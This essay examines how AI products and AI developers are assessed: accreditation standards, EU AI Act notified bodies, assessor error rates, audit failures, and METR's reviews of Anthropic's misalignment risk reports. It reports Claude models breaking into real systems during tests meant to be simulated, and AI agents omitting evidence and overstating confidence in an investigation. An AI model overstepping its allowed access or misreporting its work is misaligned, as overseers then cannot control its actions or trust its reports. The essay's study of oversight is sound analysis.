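Accreditation covers a particular kind of work. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, services and processes. Their staff must understand the product, and the body must not advise its maker. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, meaning the way a company sets goals, assigns responsibilities and corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for auditing AI management systems, including that auditors understand AI and have enough time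 for the audit.

These auditors check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. A company must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The standard sets no minimum performance for any product.

If the company that trained its pedestrian detector without night scenes applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor would check whether it had a procedure for selecting data and followed it. A good auditor might ask about lighting, but would not normally run the detector on pictures taken at night. The company could be certified and still sell a detector that misses 40% of pedestrians after dark. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to keep clients from putting the management-system mark on a product or its packaging, where buyers could mistake it for certification of the product.

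Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not make a body competent to assess technical systems. Some EU product laws have a procedure based on the manufacturer's quality system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the preferred standard for that procedure, but auditors must also show that they can make professional judgements about the product. For the AI Act's procedure, the accreditation bodies' association prefers ISO/IEC 17065, because the assessor has to review technical documentation as well as the company's management.

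Assessors need to examine the company as well as the product. A single inspection reveals little about a system that continues to learn or is hard to predict, so it matters how the company responds when something unexpected happens. Under the original AI Act, a notified body could assess the AI in some products without looking at the company's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would create the opposite gap, letting a body assess the company but not the AI. The version the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 requires both assessments.

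### Codes for kinds of AI

A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI that its designation covers. The amended Act defines them with two sets of codes. One set refers to product laws and biometric uses, and the other has eight codes for types of technology. For example:

| System | Product code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that keeps lift doors open for a child | AIP 0104, lifts | AIH 0204, image and video |
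| Program that identifies strokes in scans | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, image and video |
| Generative model that turns a quick, blurred scan into a sharp one | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0301, generative AI |
| Agent that reads a patient's monitors and adjusts a drug pump | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0401, emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A body designated for lifts and image recognition cannot assess the stroke program, because it has not shown that it understands medical devices. Designation for medical devices and image recognition does not cover the generative model, because AIH 0204 excludes generative AI. This distinction is sensible because a recognition program can miss a blood clot, but a generative model can also replace the clot with healthy-looking tissue, so the doctor would never see it.

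The code for agents is less clear. It covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", but many agents are built on general-purpose models, which AIH 0301 already covers. Authorities in different countries could reasonably disagree about whether a body needs one code or both to assess the drug pump agent. The Commission can add, remove or move codes as the technology changes.

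The codes do not depend on severity. AIH 0204 covers both a camera in a toy and one that guides a surgical robot, so the authority has to rely on the product code and its own judgement to demand more of the body that assesses the robot. Ordinary image generators are not high-risk, so they remain outside the system even though there is a code for generative AI.

### The 18-month transition

Many notified bodies already assess lifts, toys or medical devices. The European Parliament and Council let them assess high-risk AI in those products before they have a designation under the AI Act, and gave them 18 months, until late January 2028, to apply for one. They can submit a single application even if they work under several product laws.

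The permission applies only if the body's existing notification shows that it is independent of the developers it assesses, takes no part in designing their systems and works with professional integrity. The notification must also show that the body has enough competent staff, including people who know the relevant kinds of AI. An authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago would have checked the inspector's independence but probably not its knowledge of neural networks. Few bodies may therefore qualify if authorities apply the staffing condition strictly, but the condition gives no protection if they accept any existing notification.

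According to the amendment's preamble, the bodies' temporary power to assess AI lasts 18 months, but the article itself only sets a deadline for applying. The 18 months end six months before the AI requirements for products start to apply on 2 August 2028. If the preamble is right, a body whose application is still pending then could not assess AI when manufacturers have to start using a notified body.

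### What vehicle authorities must know

Paragraph 17 of UN Regulation No. 185 covers the competence of the authority that grants an approval. According to Britain's account in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it does not cover the competence of authorities that accept the approval. An accepting authority may therefore lack the expertise to notice a mistake.

The older UN Regulation No. 157, for automated driving on motorways, is a more detailed precedent. Its assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and understand how cybersecurity affects safety, and they should have qualifications or training records to prove it. This would be a reasonable minimum for a driverless taxi, but neither standard was written mainly for neural networks, so an assessor could meet these conditions without having examined a training set.

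Authorities are still working out how to apply the new regulation consistently. A workshop on its practical application first met on 15 October. GlobalAutoRegs lists the TÜV Association and OICA, the carmakers' international association, as candidates for co-secretary. Both have useful experience, but the TÜV Association represents companies that sell assessments, and OICA represents companies that need approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance from November is also meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules.

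### Are there enough assessors?

EU states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible for the AI Act, including those that designate notified bodies. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that delays in some states are holding up designations for AI-enabled medical devices. A list on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, includes planned Commission guidelines on the competence and designation of assessors.

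This is stronger evidence of slow administration than of a shortage of experts. A country could have plenty of qualified engineers but no authority to designate their employer as an assessor. The car industry, which wants to use its own employees as reviewers, is the main source of the claim that experts are scarce. RDW's 18 months of work on Tesla's system makes the claim plausible, but one unusual case cannot show how large the shortage is.

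The risk of having too few assessors is better documented for medical devices. When stricter EU rules replaced the old ones, notified bodies needed new designations and manufacturers needed new certificates. By October 2022, the bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, while about 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Too few bodies had been designated, and many manufacturers had applied late or with incomplete documents. The EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Without similar extensions, a shortage of AI assessors could keep useful products off the market or pressure assessors to work too quickly.

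Companies that want a voluntary certificate have a different problem, which is choosing an assessor. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) write in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that firms are unsure whom to hire, and refer to a data set of more than 1,400 standards related to AI. An assessor can be an expert in one of these standards but know little about the risks of a particular product.

### Private or public assessors

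Private assessors can recruit quickly when demand rises and can pay more than most governments, which helps them compete with AI companies for staff. Large firms also assess similar products from many manufacturers. Public authorities, however, receive accident reports and can compel companies to answer questions after a product goes on sale.

Because developers choose and pay their notified body, a body known for refusing certificates may lose customers. The AI Act makes it harder for developers to look for a lenient one. They must declare that they have not applied to another body for the same assessment, and bodies must tell one another about refusals. But a developer can still informally ask several bodies how strict they are before applying.

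Public assessors have this problem too. RDW, a public body, also charges applicants for its work. Because parties to the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals, a carmaker can also choose which country's authority to approach. An authority known for being slow or strict may lose applicants to one in another country.

Accountability is a stronger argument for public authorities. RDW published its fuller explanation of the Tesla approval after a debate in the Dutch parliament. A notified body can lose its designation if it does poor work, but it doesn't have to defend a certificate before a parliament. A driverless car puts people at risk who never chose it, so a public authority should make the final decision on it. Private firms can do much of the testing, as "technical services" do for vehicle authorities in Europe.

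The amended AI Act divides the work another way when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment. The company applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the body directly, but the body has less reason to please the developer because the job comes from the Commission. Products such as lifts and medical devices are excluded, so this arrangement will mainly apply to biometric systems. Extending it to those products would keep the private experts but stop developers from choosing among them, though the Commission would need enough staff to assign the work without adding to the delays.

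## How much to trust an assessor's verdict

Accreditation and independence rules keep out some bad assessors, but they don't show how often an assessor's verdicts are right, which anyone who relies on a certificate needs to know.

Engineers faced the same problem earlier with automatic systems. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See reviewed research on how people come to rely on them. They call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much fail to step in when it goes wrong, and people who trust it too little ignore a system that would have helped them. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose satellite navigation antenna cable came loose in 1995. The crew relied on the display for more than a day as the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground near Nantucket.

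Calibrated trust in an assessor means relying on a certificate as much as the record of similar certificates justifies. Lee and See add that trust should be specific. A firm's good record of checking brakes is little reason to believe its verdict on a pedestrian detector, because it may be poor at checking neural networks. Trust should also vary with the quality of the assessment. A buyer who trusts every TÜV certificate equally, whether the auditors tested the product or only read the company's procedures, will trust some of them too much.

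### What a pass is worth

In this invented example, 100 of the 1,000 systems that apply for a certificate are unsafe. The assessor passes 98% of the safe systems and catches 80% of the unsafe ones. It certifies 882 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, so about 2.2% of certified systems are unsafe. If it catches only 20% of the unsafe systems, it certifies 80 of them, and the share rises to 8.3%. Without any assessment, the share would be 10%, so the weaker assessor achieves very little.

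In general,

unsafe share = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)s]

where u is the share of applicants that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe systems that the assessor catches, and s the share of safe systems that it passes. The result depends on the applicants as much as on the assessor:

| Unsafe applicants | Unsafe systems the assessor catches | Unsafe share of certified systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
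| 10% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 16.9% |

The assessor in this table whose certified products have the best safety record misses four out of five unsafe systems. Its record looks good because most of the systems submitted to it are already safe. A low accident rate among certified products is therefore weak evidence that an assessor is good at detecting unsafe ones. A buyer would learn more from its catch rate, which is the share of unsafe systems it rejects.

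If each unsafe model of driverless car causes five deaths before an authority withdraws it, the better assessor's mistakes would lead to about 11 deaths per 100 certified models, and the weaker one's to about 42. Even the better assessor's certificate could justify releasing only a small, closely monitored fleet, not a whole fleet at once.

The same error rates matter much less to a publisher choosing an image generator. If a certified tool spoils too many pictures, the publisher might lose €500 before switching to another. The average loss is €11 with the better assessor and €42 with the weaker one, so the better certificate is worth about €30 more. A tool for editing photographs of strangers is closer to the car example, because other people bear the harm.

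A second assessor can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 80% of unsafe systems, and its errors are independent of the first assessor's, only four of the 100 unsafe systems get past both, and about 0.5% of certified systems are unsafe. But suppose 15 of the 20 unsafe systems that the first assessor missed fail only in the dark, and neither assessor tests at night. The second assessor then catches almost all of the other five, but the 15 still pass, and about 1.7% of certified systems are unsafe.

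### How assessors have failed

The best evidence on assessors' honesty comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where many polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year trial there with the regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

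Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, which means more than half of the plants with a clean report were breaking the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from picking more honest firms. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average.

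The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Leniency is also harder to detect in an assessor of AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the two numbers, but two assessors can disagree in good faith about a safety case.

Assessors can also fail because the manufacturer deceives them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women, many of them filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but announced every visit, and staff hid the industrial silicone before inspections. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers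 of ruptures.

A German patient argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud earlier. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. EU law now requires surprise audits of manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years. The case suggests measuring an assessor's catch rate separately for honest mistakes and for fraud, because TÜV Rheinland may have been good at finding errors in the documents PIP showed it and still missed the fraud.

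Part of the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX was who assessed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers make many certification decisions on its behalf. During development, Boeing gave a flight control function much more power to push the nose down. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Boeing had also rated a failure of the function in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, which reduced the scrutiny it received. The function later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

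A congressional committee later published a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. But these employees also knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, which is an advantage of delegation. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform but gave the FAA the power to approve the people Boeing selects, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

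Software companies face similar accusations. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, of drafting auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issue the reports. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with hiding security gaps in a cloud platform from its outside assessors. Neither accusation is proof of wrongdoing. But if an auditor would reach the same conclusion whatever the evidence, the audit's catch rate is zero and the buyer learns nothing from it.

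These cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often assessors fail. Only the Gujarat trial measured a failure rate, and only for one kind of audit in one state. There is hardly any comparable evidence for AI. Kim and colleagues observe that most existing methods for evaluating AI systems lack evidence of effectiveness.

### A reviewer that doubts its own methods

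An assessor can help readers judge how much to trust its verdict by publishing the weaknesses of its own review. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that nobody intended to give them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

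The assessors passed the company but warned that their catch rate might be low. If it were 20%, as with the weaker assessor in the invented example, their agreement would lower a reader's estimate of the danger only from 10% to 8.3%. They also based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training, so their verdict will be out of date as soon as a much more capable model arrives.

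The review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which made Jurkovic and colleagues think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If Anthropic had left a damaging test result out of the internal version too, the reviewers would probably not have noticed. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but redacted nothing.

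METR had agreed with Anthropic before, also with reservations. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to prove much. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, supported the claim.

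METR thus judged whether a claim is true separately from whether the developer has shown it to be true. A notified body in the same position should refuse the certificate, even if it believes the product is safe, because the developer has to supply the proof. Still, METR's detailed criticisms are more useful to a reader than a bare pass would be. Its record of agreeing doesn't show whether it would recognise a dangerous model, because as far as anyone knows it has not yet reviewed one.

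More access can improve an assessor's verdict but make it harder for others to check. Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

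Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against leaving such questions to private judgement. Researchers have no settled methods for assessing whether an AI system might escape human control, so they can develop standards only if they can examine and dispute one another's evidence. This objection is weaker for a brake test, because engineers already agree on how to measure stopping distance. An assessor can keep the design secret and still publish a result that other engineers can interpret.

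In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the reviewer, METR, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out owning shares in the company, but friendships are harder to regulate. METR's published criticisms are evidence against simple favouritism, but criticising a friend's survey is easier than announcing that the friend's product is too dangerous to use.

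### Measuring an assessor's errors

An authority could have another team repeat a random sample of assessments, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If a repeat costs €100,000 and the authority checks 50 out of 1,000 certificates, the checks add €5,000 to the cost of each certificate. That is affordable for a car but not for most image tools. In the invented example, the 50 repeats would uncover about one unsafe system if the assessor is good and about four if it is poor, and chance could easily make the two hard to tell apart. There may also be only a few driverless cars to sample. The second team has to see the same trade secrets, and it must use different methods, or it may miss the same problems.

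Planting faults in submissions directly measures how often an assessor catches them. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office submitted 20 fictitious products to Energy Star, the federal programme that labels efficient appliances. Fifteen received the label, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, and only two were rejected. At the time, Energy Star relied largely on what manufacturers reported. It began requiring independent certification the following year.

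For AI, an authority could take an old case file with the developer's permission, plant a fault in it, such as copying training images into the test set or deleting the results for night driving, and submit it to an assessor as a new application. Twenty such files would be enough to tell the two invented assessors apart, because the better one would catch about 16 of the faults and the weaker one about four, with less than a 0.3% chance of catching ten or more. No company's current secrets would be at risk. The main difficulty is making the files believable, because an assessor that suspects a test may take more care than usual. The method also measures only how well an assessor finds faults that somebody thought to plant.

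Publishing each assessor's record would be much cheaper. The record could list how many certificates the assessor granted and refused, and how many certified products were later recalled for safety reasons. These counts reveal almost nothing about any product's design, so confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold them. But they accumulate slowly, and an assessor with ten certified cars and no recalls could still be wrong about one car in four, at 95% confidence. An assessor can also look worse for accepting difficult applicants, and the counts don't include defects that never lead to a recall.

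Random assignment removes an assessor's reason to please the developer, and it has few drawbacks if there are enough competent assessors. If only two firms in Europe understood a new kind of driving software, a lottery between them would change little. Developers could also no longer choose a firm they trust with their source code, so the authority would have to enforce confidentiality strictly and exclude firms that work for competitors. Random assignment does not by itself show how good each assessor is, but it makes their published records fairer to compare, because over time each receives a similar mix of applicants.

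Liability gives assessors a financial reason to find faults. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. Insurers, in turn, have good reason to ask how an assessor works. However, courts are slow. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in the PIP case in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

Too much liability would drive out good assessors along with bad ones. Suppose each unsafe car that an assessor certifies causes €10 million in damage, and courts make the assessor pay half. Even the better of the two invented assessors would pay an average of about €110,000 per certificate, so it would have to charge more than that or refuse unusual-looking products. Holding assessors liable only for negligence avoids much of this problem, but then courts have to decide what a careful assessor would have found. Liability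 also works best when victims can trace the harm to a product, and rejected job applicants rarely can.

For driverless cars, planted faults and random assignment seem worthwhile, since one wrong certificate can lead to several deaths. A publisher choosing an image generator doesn't need these measures, because it can check a few hundred pictures itself.

### When AI does the assessing

AI models can read far more evidence than a team of people can, so developers and investigators already use them to review it. An assessor that relies on such a tool needs to know what share of real problems it catches, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it tends to miss the same problems as the other checks.

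Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search tool's mistake and a partial test of its replacement. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. The scan relied on a search by AI agents and found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered this set while collecting material for an outside review by METR, so the review helped before METR had read anything.

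Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged. The new scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them tested the scan much as planted faults would, but four is a very small sample. A tool that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence of how well the scan would find other kinds of incidents.

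Another investigation had worse results with AI agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 700 AI agents took part. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol agents that helped with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, which human investigators would also have needed.

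Cross-checking a verdict with several AI models may add less assurance than it seems to. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger and more accurate models, the correlation was high even between models from different companies. Two AI assessors could therefore miss the same faults, as would two human assessors who never test at night.

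The danger grows if developers also use AI to write the evidence. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, propose that language models draft failure analyses and safety documents for car electronics. They consider the risk of invented content unacceptable when models work alone, so they want to tie every draft to a database that links requirements to tests and evidence. They report no experiments with this design. If a model leaves a hazard out of a safety case, an assessor who checks the document with a similar model may not notice the omission. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of risks from its own models. Such a review may well find mistakes, but a clean result adds little confidence until somebody has tested how many planted mistakes Claude finds.

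Having a person approve the tool's conclusions is not a reliable remedy. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners rely too much on automation, and that training alone does not prevent this. He also cites a study in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not the advice was right.

Tan prefers to set the rules for accepting AI-made work in advance. He tried this on the design of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the spar's shape passed all 23 automatic checks required before anyone could use it. The calculated stresses also looked good, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough did not meet the limits he had set beforehand, so the workflow referred the question to engineering judgement instead of recording a pass. This was one demonstration by the method's own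 author, and he does not claim that it makes the whole process dependable. But an assessor could adopt the same rule and never count a favourable number with weak support as a pass.

AI tools are easier to test than human assessors. An authority could plant 1,000 faults in copies of old case files, run the tool on all of them overnight, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Suppose the tool finds 95% of the test images that are near-copies of training images, but only 30% of the cases in which a road condition is missing from the data. The assessor can leave most of the search for copies to the tool, but still has to ask in person when the camera cars were on the road.
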